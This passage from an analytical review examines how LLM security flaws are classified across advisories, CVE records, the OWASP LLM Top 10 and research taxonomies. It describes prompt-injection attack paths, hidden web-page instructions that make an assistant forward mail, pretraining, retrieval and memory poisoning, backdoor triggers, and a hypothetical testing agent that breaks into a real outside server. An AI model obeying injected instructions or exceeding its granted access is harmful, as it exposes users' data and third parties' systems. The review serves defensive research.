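To assign OWASP labels, Shifat and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the 260 advisories that affected LLM-associated or possibly LLM-associated packages. Two of the researchers independently read each advisory, looked at what the package does and worked out how an attack would proceed. They could assign an advisory to several of the ten OWASP categories, or to "miscellaneous" if none applied.

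Before the researchers discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.76 by Cohen's kappa and 0.95 by Gwet's AC1. Most advisories lack most of the labels, so kappa is the stricter measure here, and 0.76 is respectable. But the researchers do not report agreement for each category, so it is unclear whether they agreed as well on a broad label like supply chain as on a narrow one.

| OWASP category | Advisories |
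|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |
| Total labels | 136 |

Because 37 of the advisories carry more than one label, the shares add up to 136 per cent. Supply chain applies to 44 per cent of the advisories but makes up 32 per cent of the labels. Its lead is too large to be sampling error. The order of the next four categories is much less certain, since only three advisories separate second place from fifth.

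Shifat and colleagues don't say how many advisories they labelled miscellaneous, but their other figures imply that 16 to 19 of the 100 did not fit the OWASP list, even though nearly all the sampled packages exist to run or coordinate language models. They count how often each pair of categories occurs together, and the counts add up to 74 pairs. An advisory with two labels contributes one pair, one with three labels contributes three, and one with four contributes six. To produce 74 pairs, the 37 advisories with more than one label must have between 89 and 92 labels. That leaves 44 to 47 of the 136 OWASP labels for the 63 advisories with a single label, so the other 16 to 19 must be miscellaneous.

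The supply chain figure also depends on how broadly the labeller read OWASP's category, which covers risks from compromised models, data, tools or dependencies. Every package in the sample is a dependency of somebody's software, so the label could have been applied to nearly all of them or to very few. Shifat and colleagues take the 44 advisories as a sign that exposure is concentrated more in the surrounding software than in the models. That may well be true, but a database of software packages was unlikely to contain many flaws in a model's weights.

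The same limitation probably explains the two empty categories. Shifat and colleagues suggest gaps in reporting are responsible, which seems right. An advisory lists a package and its affected versions, but a false statement by a model usually can't be tied to a package version, and a leaked system prompt often belongs to one company's deployed application.

### The defect and the path to it

OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025), one of the sampled advisories, shows what the second set of labels adds. It describes a small server that gives models a tool for finding which program is using a network port. The server puts the tool's input straight into an operating system command. The advisory carries CWE-77 and CWE-78, which would also apply to the same flaw in software that doesn't use language models. Only the free-text description explains that an attacker could use prompt injection to make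 a model call the tool with harmful input.

Shifat and colleagues describe the attack path in three steps. The attacker influences the prompt (prompt injection), nothing checks what the model passes to the tool (improper output handling), and the tool can run commands on the machine (excessive agency). Seven of the 100 advisories have all three labels.

The two vocabularies also suggest different repairs. The CWE classes point to the vulnerable line of code, so the advisory recommends passing the input to the command as a separate argument. The OWASP labels concern who can influence the model and what its tools may do. After the code fix, an attacker could still get the model to call the tool, but the tool would no longer run the attacker's commands.

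Shifat and colleagues counted how often each OWASP category appears in the same advisory as each CWE class. The table below arranges their reported counts by CWE class. They list only the more frequent pairs, so a dash does not necessarily mean zero.

| Weakness class | Supply chain | Excessive agency | Prompt injection | Output handling | Poisoning | Unbounded consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
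| Command injection (CWE-77) | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| OS command injection (CWE-78) | 9 | 5 | – | 3 | – | – |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 5 | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 5 | – | – | – | 4 | – |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 6 | – | – | – | – | – |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | – | – | 4 | – | – | – |
| Allocation without limits (CWE-770) | – | – | – | – | – | 5 |

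CWE-77 appears on 11 advisories in the sample. Eight of them are also labeled excessive agency, and five are labeled prompt injection. Filtering the database for CWE-77 would find all 11 but would not show which ones an attacker can reach through a model. Filtering by OWASP category gives a programmer little indication of what to repair, since the supply chain category covers 37 different CWE classes.

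Some of the pairings are debatable. Four of the seven poisoning labels were applied to deserialization flaws, but code hidden in a file can take over a server without changing how a model behaves. The labellers may have treated any model file containing malicious code as poisoned.

It can also be hard to establish that a model is part of the attack path. Shifat and colleagues' main example is a flaw in spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to a text-processing toolkit. They describe an attack that works through prompt templates and model-generated content. GCVE's *GHSA-793V-GXFP-9Q9H* (2025) reproduces the full advisory, which has a one-sentence description and two CWE classes, one for code injection and one for template engines. It mentions an attacker putting harmful content in the template field but doesn't mention model output. Software normally fills in a prompt template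 before sending the prompt to the model, so the harmful code could run without the model doing anything. When a description is this short, labellers have to infer the attack from what they know about the package, and they may get it wrong.

### What the advisory form leaves out

The form for creating an advisory is part of the problem. GitHub's *Creating a security advisory* lists the form's fields: a title, a CVE identifier, a description, the affected products and versions, the severity, the CWE classes, and credits, which can include a tool that helped find the flaw. The form has no field for whether the software uses a language model, whether an attack passes through one, or what the model has permission to do. A maintainer can explain this in the description, as in the advisory for the port tool, but anyone counting such cases then has to search for keywords and read the results.

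Maintainers could partly describe an LLM vulnerability in an advisory's CWE field. For example, they could select MITRE's class for prompts that fail to separate instructions from user input, but this would not record what the model's tools are allowed to do.

CVE records pose a similar difficulty. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, designed a system of several AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain, and those about attacks on AI itself. GCVE, an initiative for numbering and publishing vulnerabilities, has proposed in *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026) that publishers be able to note when AI helped to write, enrich or analyse a record. This note does not show whether the flaw itself involves AI, since an ordinary web flaw would qualify if a chatbot had drafted its description.

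A yes-or-no field for whether model output can reach the vulnerable code would probably help more than asking maintainers to choose among ten OWASP categories. Maintainers would still have to judge some difficult cases, such as spacy-llm, but researchers could repeat each other's searches.

### Applications and inference frameworks

Shifat and colleagues grouped chat applications with the engines that run models. In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu separated the two and found quite different flaws in each. They first chose 89 popular open-source applications that would be largely useless without a language model. Of these, 54 could run models locally, and they identified three widely used inference frameworks behind them: llama.cpp, vLLM and Amazon's SageMaker Python kit. They then collected the 50 advisories these projects had published on GitHub up to June 2025, 21 for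 applications and 29 for frameworks.

Because the researchers chose the projects before looking for flaws, their study also shows how many had no published advisory: 79 of the 89 applications. Those 79 are not necessarily safe, since their maintainers may not have found any flaws, or may fix them without announcing them.

The applications mostly had common website vulnerabilities. Six advisories concerned server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server fetch an address of the attacker's choosing, and five concerned stored cross-site scripting. In the frameworks, the most common problems were denial of service (ten advisories) and remote code execution (seven), and there were also various memory errors. A company that runs its own models therefore faces two rather different sets of flaws, which a combined count would obscure. However, the framework figures largely reflect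 one project, because 18 of the 29 framework advisories were for vLLM.

A count of CWE classes also misses many of the study's advisories. Fifteen of the 29 framework advisories had no CWE class, compared with three of the 21 for applications. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues attribute many of these gaps to features specific to language models. One is prefix caching, in which a server saves its work on the start of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way. The second answer then arrives sooner, so an attacker who measures the delay may learn what someone else has asked.

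They argue that CWE was not designed for this kind of software. That may be true of some cases, but they concede that the memory and deserialization flaws among the 15 could have been assigned a class. They also mention malformed regular expressions and denial of service, and Shifat and colleagues' list includes classes for inefficient regular expressions and resource exhaustion. In some cases the maintainers may simply have left the field empty.

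Gomez-Rangel and colleagues call a flaw LLM-specific if it directly affects the model's functioning or exposes data connected with it. Only three of the application advisories described such flaws. These flaws exposed an access token for a local model server, users' chats, and an API key, and each resulted from a missing or inadequate access check. This definition is a third way of deciding whether a flaw involves a model, based on what an attacker gains. It can give a different result from a test based on the attacker's path, because someone could reach a user's chats through an ordinary web request without sending the model any input.

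The study also estimates how long vulnerable versions were in circulation before a fix. The median was 41 days for applications and 398.5 days for frameworks. These intervals don't measure how quickly maintainers responded, because they start when the vulnerable version was released, often long before anyone knew about the flaw. When an advisory gave no starting version, as with 14 framework flaws, the researchers assumed the flaw had been there since the project's first release. The longest interval, 2,340 days, must be from the SageMaker kit, which dates from 2017, because the other two frameworks first appeared in 2023.

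The repair data also contain some inconsistencies. One table lists 29 patched framework flaws and one unpatched, although there were only 29 in total. The token leak in AnythingLLM is listed as patched in a table but described as unpatched in the text. The large gap between the medians probably reflects a real difference, but its exact size is unreliable.

### Vulnerable packages in model repositories

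An advisory lists the vulnerable versions of a package, but not the projects that still depend on them. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied these dependencies in 52 repositories containing the code of open-source language models. They used the import statements to identify 482 Python packages, then looked these up in a database kept by the security company Snyk and found 890 known vulnerabilities in total.

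Liu and colleagues then checked the configuration files, which tell an installer which package versions to fetch. Of 33 repositories with such a file, 25 (76 per cent) allowed at least one vulnerable version. (Elsewhere they count 30 repositories with a file.) Hugging Face's Transformers library was the worst case. Repositories specified it in 22 places, and 18 of those included vulnerable versions.

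Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this measures exposure, since a project may never call the vulnerable part of a package. Their treatment of version ranges also inflates the result somewhat. They count a requirement for a certain version "or later" as vulnerable if any version in that range has a known flaw, but someone installing the software today would normally get the newest compatible version, which may well be fixed. Exact version requirements avoid this problem, and 19.8 per cent of them specified a vulnerable version, compared with 28.5 per cent of looser requirements that allowed one.

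The total of 890 vulnerabilities is less informative because 632 of them come from three packages: TensorFlow, a general machine learning framework; Django, a framework for building websites; and Ansible, a tool for configuring servers. All of a package's past vulnerabilities were counted if any of the 52 repositories imported it even once. Denial of service is the most common type, with 262 cases, whereas injection is the most common in Shifat and colleagues' advisories. TensorFlow may explain much of that difference, as it accounted for 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2021, the peak year.

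Liu and colleagues found that the median time between the release of a vulnerable version and the disclosure of the flaw was 56.2 months for packages used by language models, against 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. They suggest that packages used by language models receive less scrutiny. But TensorFlow is among the most popular packages in their set, and a large batch of old flaws found there could lengthen the median by itself.

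The repositories' records show how maintainers deal with inherited flaws. Liu and colleagues searched them for merged changes related to security and confirmed that 100 addressed real vulnerabilities. Of these changes, 79 upgraded a package. Half of the upgrades came quickly, within 11 days of the fixed version's release, but all 100 changes came from nine of the 52 repositories. Some of the other 43 may have upgraded packages without mentioning security, and a search for words such as "vulnerability" and "CVE" would miss those upgrades.

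## Incident records and practitioner votes

Security advisories can include flaws that nobody has exploited and omit harms that models have caused, so a catalogue that ranks risks by harm needs other evidence, such as incident records or the judgement of people who defend these systems. The OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on judgement alone until August 2026, when its leaders gave incident records a quarter of the weight. However, most of those "incidents" are vulnerability records much like those in the studies of CVE entries and advisories.

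### Three editions of the list

For the first edition, in 2023, nearly 500 volunteers wrote up 43 possible threats and voted in several rounds until ten were left. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at that point. The second edition came out in November 2024 as the 2025 list, and practitioners' judgement again decided the order.

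The third edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications appeared in early August 2026. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) reports that one OWASP page gave the date as 3 August and the document's cover gave 4 August, while the project's main page still presented the 2025 list as the latest. Citations of "the current list" from that month may therefore refer to the 2025 list.

The table below gives the 2026 order. The 2023 column shows the nearest equivalent, since several names and definitions have changed.

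| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | 4 (model denial of service) |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | 9 (overreliance) |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (system prompt leakage) | – |
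| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | – |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | 2 |

Unbounded consumption rose four places and excessive agency rose three, although *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from Invicti, a company that sells security testing, describes excessive agency's rise as the biggest. Improper output handling, the category that fits SQLBot's unchecked database commands, has fallen in both revisions and is now last.

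Some categories also became broader. System prompt leakage covered the instructions a developer places before each conversation, while hidden context exposure also covers descriptions of the model's tools, policy text that the application retrieves, and anything else the model receives but the user is not meant to see. According to an SC Media article produced with OWASP, developers should assume that outsiders can discover all of this and should keep passwords and access tokens out of it. Unbounded consumption now centres on requests that cost an attacker almost nothing but make the application do a great deal of expensive work. Even improper output handling became broader and now includes programs that automatically fetch links from a model's answer, so a category can cover more flaws than before and still drop in the ranking.

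In the 2026 document, OWASP tries to organise the list's mixture of attacks, faults and outcomes. Eric describes a diagram with three rings. The outer ring holds ways into a system and the centre holds the final impacts. Between them are four risks that make an attack worse: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. OWASP drew these four with dotted outlines because they can belong to more than one ring. For example, a compromised tool can start an attack as well as amplify one.

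Eric's own grouping is closer to a lifecycle. Six of the ten risks arise while an application handles a request, and limiting permissions helps with all six. Supply chain and poisoning risks affect models, data or components that persist between requests, so checking individual requests cannot replace checking their sources. Eric's last group contains unbounded consumption and misinformation, which can lead to higher bills and less trust.

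### Who voted, and on what

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) gives the fullest account of the 2026 method. Lambros and Wilson lead the OWASP list, but they wrote the analysis in their own names, not on behalf of the organisation. They are unusually open about the work's weaknesses, and most of the problems below are visible only because they published so much detail.

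The vote was a survey in which about 29 people scored each candidate risk for importance, and their scores carry three quarters of the weight. Lambros and Wilson do not describe who the respondents were or how the project chose them. OWASP (2026) credits "hundreds of AI security experts" with contributing to the new edition, and Invicti writes of the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. These larger numbers may well include people who drafted and reviewed text but did not vote.

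The respondents scored 20 candidates. Ten came from the 2025 list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that the working group folded into broader ones. The group left all six new candidates off the published list, although voters ranked two of them highly. Persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants content in memory that an agent keeps between conversations, came fourth, and attacks through MCP tool connections came seventh. Misinformation stayed on the list although it came 13th.

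The vote and the incident data determined the order of the ten risks but not which ten were included, and the list does not consist of the ten highest-scoring risks. OWASP may have had a good reason to leave out the two new candidates, since both concern agents and it has had a separate top ten for agents since December 2025.

### What the incident records contain

Lambros and Wilson started with 7,714 records and could label 6,639 of them. Of the labelled records, 6,297 (95 per cent) came from the CVE list, GitHub's advisories and OSV. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, a database of AI harms and controversies whose entries mostly summarise news stories.

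A CVE record documents a flaw in a product, but usually not whether anyone has used it to do harm. If an incident is an event in which harm or a breach occurred, only the 342 AIAAIC entries could count as incidents, and some of those are controversies rather than events. Lambros and Wilson also don't mention removing duplicates across the three vulnerability databases, so they may have counted the same flaw two or three times.

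Of the 6,639 labelled records, 2,394 were rejected because they describe no weakness in a language model, which leaves 4,245. The researchers had searched the vulnerability databases for general terms such as "AI" and "machine learning". At least 2,052 of the rejected records came from these databases, since AIAAIC supplied only 342 records in total, and they are more likely to be ordinary flaws in software whose description mentions AI. Lambros and Wilson describe the rejected records as real harms from other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people and hiring tools that discriminate, but this can't be true of most of them.

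Three language models sorted the records, each assigning a record to one of the 20 candidates or marking it as out of scope. However, a later passage says that the 2026 classifier filed every record under some risk. In a checked sample, about 38 per cent of the records belonged under none of the risks. It is unclear which procedure produced the final counts.

To measure the errors, one of the project's authors labelled 1,200 records by hand. The reviewer first chose a label from the text alone, then looked at the models' votes and made a final decision. The first choice differed from the models' consensus in about 900 cases (75 per cent), but the final decision differed in only 553. The reviewer therefore switched to the models' answer after seeing it in at least about 350 cases. Some of those switches must have corrected honest mistakes, but the answer key is not independent of the models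 it is used to check. With only one reviewer, inter-rater agreement also cannot be measured.

The classifier's accuracy varied greatly between categories. When it labelled a record as prompt injection or supply chain, it was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for hidden context exposure and 13 per cent for vector and embedding weaknesses. Another OWASP group had selected and labelled a second set of 46 incidents involving agents, and the classifier's labels matched the group's only 26 per cent of the time. Lambros and Wilson call this modest corroboration, which seems to overstate the agreement.

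### Correcting the counts

Lambros and Wilson tried to correct for these errors statistically. Two measures matter here. Precision is the share of records under a label that really belong there, and recall is the share of the records belonging there that the classifier found. In simplified form:

estimated true number = labelled number × precision / recall

If the classifier files 100 records under one risk with a precision of 13 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent, 13 of those records are correctly filed. These are half of the records that belong there, so the estimated total is 26. The actual model uses ranges of plausible values instead of single numbers, and it produces a range of possible ranks for each risk.

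The researchers had no measurements for much of the AIAAIC material. They assumed a precision of about 50 per cent for all of it, and a recall of about 1 per cent for 16 of the 20 candidates. Under the simplified formula, each AIAAIC record for those 16 candidates counts as 50 records. Lambros and Wilson call the recall assumption conservative, but it gives a few hundred news summaries a large influence over the result.

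This probably affects misinformation most. Misinformation ranks second of the 20 candidates in the incident data, and Lambros and Wilson say that this rank rests on the AIAAIC records. They don't say whether it is one of the 16 candidates with an assumed recall. If it is, its high rank could largely reflect that assumption. Even if it isn't, a political deepfake could equally be classified as misinformation, deliberate abuse of AI, or an attack that uses images and sound, and human reviewers also found these categories hard to separate.

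Invicti concludes from the ranking that many teams underestimate misinformation. That may be true, especially where an agent acts on a wrong answer before anyone reads it, but Lambros and Wilson themselves warn that the gap between the vote and the data does not measure how underrated the risk is.

### How the weights work

The final ranking gives the vote a weight of 75 per cent and the incident data 25 per cent. Under these weights, a risk can come first even if the incidents alone would leave it outside the top ten. Suppose there are 20 candidates, each one's score is three quarters of its rank in the vote plus one quarter of its rank by incidents, and the lowest score ranks first.

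| Invented risk | Rank in the vote | Rank by incidents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 | 3.75 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 4.00 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 4.25 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 4.50 |
| E | 13 | 2 | 10.25 |

Risk A comes first because any candidate that voters rank fifth or lower scores at least 4.00. With equal weights, A would score 6.5 and fall behind B, C and D. A would also lose first place under the original weights if B ranked third by incidents instead of tenth, because B would then score 2.25.

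In the real calculation, prompt injection came first in the vote and 12th by incidents, while sensitive information disclosure was near the top of both. When Lambros and Wilson combined only the ranks, as in the example, sensitive information disclosure won. Their main method, which also accounts for how far apart the risks are, puts prompt injection first, so they report the two as joint leaders. OWASP's published list has to put one of them first, and OWASP chose prompt injection.

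The incident data did not directly affect the placement of three of the ten risks: data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption. Nearly all the records for each came from one kind of source, so the researchers could not cross-check them and used the vote alone. Unbounded consumption therefore made the largest climb on the list based on the opinions of about 29 people. The advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled offer some evidence on this risk.

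Many of the other changes in rank are also less certain than the numbered list makes them look. Excessive agency did rise, but its range of plausible ranks overlaps with those of supply chain and poisoning, so third place is barely distinguishable from fifth. Lambros and Wilson decline to rank the last four risks against each other. Improper output handling has clearly left the top half, but there is little basis for placing it tenth rather than seventh, and misinformation's rise from ninth to seventh means very little.

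The vote and the incident data agreed only weakly across the 17 candidates that could be compared. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in rank more than small ones, was 0.20, with a plausible range from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be no better than chance.

They nevertheless describe the expert ranking as robust, because four other language models failed to sort the records better than the original classifier. That test concerns the incident ranking. It cannot confirm or undermine the expert ranking, which comes from a vote and does not depend on any classifier. Three of the four models had also taken part in the three-model labelling, so the comparison is less independent than it sounds.

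### Why prompt injection has so few records

OWASP attributes prompt injection's low rank in incident records to good defences, and calls this a defence effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the OWASP document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

The idea is reasonable, particularly if the defences limit what a deceived model can do. An agent that follows a hidden instruction but has no permission to send mail may cause no harm worth recording. Defences inside the model are a less convincing explanation. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo also told ReversingLabs that parameterized queries are a clean remedy for SQL injection, but that nothing comparable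 separates instructions from data in a prompt.

The explanation also fits the corpus poorly. Because 95 per cent of the records come from vulnerability databases, the counts mostly reflect how often people find and report flaws. Attention tends to raise those counts, as huntr's bounties probably did for AI tools. If security teams are putting more effort into prompt injection than into anything else, one would expect many advisories about it.

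A simpler explanation is that each record received only one label. Prompt injection is usually the first step of an attack that ends in something else, such as stolen data or a command run on a server, and a labeller who must pick one category may well pick the end result. When Shifat and colleagues allowed several labels per advisory, prompt injection was the third most common. The statistical correction doesn't solve this, because the human reviewer's reference labels are also limited to one per record.

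Many injection flaws probably never reach these databases, because they are in hosted assistants that a company can fix without publishing a record. An office worker may never find out that their assistant followed a hidden instruction in an email.

Voters may also overrate prompt injection. It has topped every edition, and Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that last year's list and recent news can influence a vote. Its low rank by incidents is also uncertain, with a plausible range from fourth to 18th. OWASP says incidents alone would leave it outside the top ten, which is true of the middle estimate, but the data are also compatible with a rank well inside the ten.

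Researchers could test the defence effect by comparing similar products with strong and weak protection, or by following the same products as their protection improves. Nobody has yet done this with the OWASP corpus. Until someone does, the single label and the missing hosted services seem likelier to explain most of the gap, because both would lower the count however good the defences were. Lambros and Wilson say memory poisoning is nearly absent because the threat is too new to have left a record, which may also be right. But if a low count can mean either strong defences or a new threat, voters have little reason to change their minds based on counts alone.

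Outsiders can check some of this work because Lambros and Wilson have published the labels, the reviewer's decisions and the text of 6,142 records. But they replaced the original CVE and advisory numbers with their own, so nobody can directly match a record to its source or look up whether anyone exploited the flaw.

### Collections that start from harm

Some databases record events whether or not anyone has identified a flaw. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, so that developers can avoid repeating them. These can include a false legal citation or a discriminatory decision, neither of which would get a CVE number. Anyone can submit a published account, usually a news story. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database, and they record the date, the alleged developer and deployer, and the people allegedly harmed.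 They use "alleged" because they generally rely on the published accounts and do not examine the system. The collection depends on what journalists notice, and a news story rarely gives enough detail to identify the vulnerability.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) describes failures in particular models, datasets or systems, with evidence such as test results. Contributors classify each failure by type (security, ethics or performance) and by the stage of development it concerns. A model that gives worse answers about one group of people can have an entry even if no attacker is involved and nobody has documented a specific injury.

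Neither collection gives someone who finds a new flaw a reliable way to reach every affected company. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, but each company has its own rules on what to report and where. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report form for flaws in general-purpose AI. They also proposed legal protection for good-faith testers and a shared service to send each report to all affected companies. The form would record the system and its version, what happened, how to reproduce it, and which policy or expectation the behaviour violated. This kind of form suits safety flaws better than an advisory does because it does not require a vulnerable package.

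New European rules should produce better evidence about which software flaws attackers use. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, reports that since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours. If authorities published even summary counts, researchers could separate exploited flaws from those that are only theoretical. However, Constantin notes that the rules cover products, not how a company deploys an agent.

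A failure during testing can go unrecorded in nearly all of these channels. Suppose an AI company asks an agent to break into practice computers on a network that should be sealed but is misconfigured, and the agent breaks into another firm's real server. This is a serious incident, but there is no outside attacker, and the company has no flawed product that could be given a CVE number. If the agent used an unknown flaw in the server's software, that flaw might get its own CVE number, but the record need not mention the agent.

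Excessive agency is the OWASP category that fits best, because the agent had access that its task did not require. But OWASP wrote its list for finished applications, and this failure happened before the application was finished. The AI Incident Database could record the case only after someone published an account of it. The affected firm may see just an ordinary intrusion in its logs, while the AI company holds the agent's instructions, the network settings and the record of each action. Researchers would probably never learn that a model was involved unless the AI company disclosed it, and they would still depend on the company to include details such as whether the agent had evidence that the server was real and how long the staff took to notice.

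## Classifications built from the research literature

Jailbreaks, memorized training data and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger) seldom get a CVE number, but researchers have written many papers about them. Reviews of this research therefore cover flaws that bug hunters and package maintainers mostly miss. However, a paper usually reports a test of an attack, so reviews contain little information about how often anyone uses these attacks on real products.

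### From papers to categories

Some reviewers use citation chasing: they start with a few papers they already know, called seed papers, then follow the references in them and look up later papers that cite them. Others run a fixed query in publication databases and apply inclusion rules to the results, such as a range of years. Both groups then read the papers and fill in a coding sheet, a form with the same fields for each paper. Those fields become the categories of the taxonomy.

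Natanzi and Tang found papers by citation chasing, starting from seed papers on language model security, privacy, retrieval, agents and attacks on machine learning. They checked the result against the OWASP, MITRE and NIST lists. They wanted to organise the field and did not try to collect every paper. They do not list the seed papers or say how many papers they coded, so nobody can repeat the selection or judge how complete it is.

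Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) describe a more formal search in *Securing Educational LLMs*. They queried three databases for work from 2020 to 2024 and found 1,542 records. They removed duplicates and screened titles and abstracts, which left 816, then cut these to 60 through closer reading and a final selection. They added ten more by hand. Some of the printed rules conflict, since one admits preprints and another excludes studies without peer review. The printed query also omits "attack", which is odd because the word is on the keyword list and the study produced a taxonomy of attacks.

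De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues (2025), in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, also publish their search queries. They accepted mainly peer-reviewed papers from 2021 to 2025 and ended up with 66. Another team could repeat the first step of this search, or of Zahid and colleagues', and get a roughly similar set of papers.

Another team might classify the same papers quite differently. None of these three reviews reports how often two people independently gave a paper the same label, whereas the studies of reported flaws and advisories give kappa figures for agreement.

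### Several labels for each attack

Natanzi and Tang include an older kind of software flaw only if a language model changes how the attack works or what it can do. One of their examples is a model that writes SQL from ordinary language, so SQLBot would qualify. The table below applies the five fields of their coding sheet to SQLBot and to a web page with hidden instructions that make an assistant forward private mail. The labels are illustrative and do not come from the survey.

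| Field | SQLBot | Web page that hijacks an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle stage | Prompting; tool execution | Retrieval; tool execution |
| Security objective | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Confidentiality, privacy, agency control |
| Attacker capability | Sending prompts | Control of a page the assistant reads |
| Attack mechanism | Injection | Injection, tool misuse |
| Defence layer | Output checks, limited privileges | Separation of context, limited privileges |

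The survey's eight stages run from data collection to maintenance. Three of its eight security objectives are the traditional aims of information security: confidentiality (keeping information from people who should not have it), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping the service running). Natanzi and Tang add safety, privacy, fairness, accountability (being able to reconstruct what caused an action) and agency control (keeping a model within the user's intentions and its own permissions).

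If the only categories were the traditional three of confidentiality, integrity and availability, a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions would have to count as a loss of integrity, which misses most of what is wrong with it. Natanzi and Tang classify it under both integrity and safety.

One classification lists the main objectives at risk for 11 families of attack. Resource exhaustion threatens only availability. Tool misuse and supply chain compromise each threaten the same seven of the eight objectives, all except fairness, so they can't be distinguished by the objectives at risk. They differ in the attacker's capability. In tool misuse, the attacker controls a prompt or a tool's output, while in supply chain compromise, the attacker controls a package or model file.

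Fairness is marked in only one row of the table, the one for poisoning and backdoors. The survey discusses biased training data elsewhere, but much of that bias does not come from an attack, so the table of attacks does not include it.

Natanzi and Tang describe seven types of attacker:

- a user who can only send prompts
- someone who sends many queries and adapts to the answers
- someone who controls outside content that the system may read
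- someone who can influence training data
- someone who supplies fine-tuning data or adapters (small files that change a model's behaviour)
- someone who can tamper with packages or model files
- an insider with access to logs, prompts or settings

One person can be several of these in turn. This field is often more useful to a defender than the name of the attack. A company whose assistant reads only documents written by its own staff has fewer potential attackers than one whose assistant reads the open web, even though both would list "indirect prompt injection" as a risk.

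An attack can have several labels in any field, so shares could add up to more than 100 per cent. This problem does not arise in Natanzi and Tang's survey because they publish no counts.

### Poisoning at different stages

Natanzi and Tang name several things that attackers can poison. The table lists five, with the access an attacker needs and the likely repair for each.

| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Likely repair |
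|---|---|---|
| Text that developers collect for pretraining | Publishing or editing a source | Retraining, or limits on what the model can do |
| Example answers or preference ratings used in post-training | Contributing examples or feedback | New fine-tuning, then a repeat of the safety tests |
| Documents in a retrieval store | Adding a document or editing an indexed page | Deleting the document and updating the index |
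| An assistant's memory | Getting false or malicious content saved | Deleting the entry and checking later sessions |
| The description of a tool | Control of the tool or its listing | Correcting or removing the tool |

The possible harm also differs. In the survey's table of objectives, poisoned training data mainly threatens integrity, safety and fairness. A poisoned retrieval document also threatens confidentiality and privacy, because it can contain instructions to reveal any private material in the assistant's context.

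Attacks within a single stage also differ. *LLM Security* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) describes two ways to poison text before pretraining. In split-view poisoning, someone changes a web page after a dataset's compilers have indexed it, so developers later download the altered version. In front-running poisoning, someone edits a site such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, which keeps the edit even if it is soon removed from the site. Comparing each download with a fingerprint of the original page would expose the first method but not the second, because the original in that case is the poisoned snapshot.

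Reviewers also disagree about whether backdoors are a kind of poisoning. Natanzi and Tang call them a special case. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal treat the two separately and define a backdoor by how the trained model F* behaves:

F*(x) = y for ordinary input, and F*(x*) = y* for input with the trigger

Here y is the normal answer and y* is the one the attacker wants. Zahid and colleagues define poisoning more loosely, as changing the training data so that the model makes wrong predictions, often with no visible drop in overall accuracy. The definitions overlap because adding examples that contain a trigger is one way to change the training data. Their taxonomy lists three kinds of poisoning and four kinds of backdoor, so it has seven kinds of poisoning if backdoors are included and three if they are not.

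Some cases involve two stages. De Maio and colleagues describe research in which poisoned fine-tuning data gave a model a trigger that later made a retrieval system leak documents. They discuss it under deployment, where the leak happens, although the attacker planted the trigger during training.

### Training, inference and deployment

De Maio and colleagues sort 17 vulnerabilities into three phases. Six belong to training, eight to inference (when the model answers users) and three to deployment, by which they mean building the model into an application. They compared four earlier surveys to focus on neglected topics, and chose eight vulnerabilities to discuss in detail.

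The paper states its selection rule in two ways. In the abstract, a vulnerability counts as neglected, and gets detailed treatment, if at least three of the four surveys omit it. In the methods section, a vulnerability gets only brief treatment if at least three surveys include it. A vulnerability found in exactly two surveys therefore counts as neglected under the second rule but not under the first. The choice of surveys also affects the result, because one of the four covers only privacy threats, which makes vulnerabilities unrelated to privacy more likely to count as neglected.

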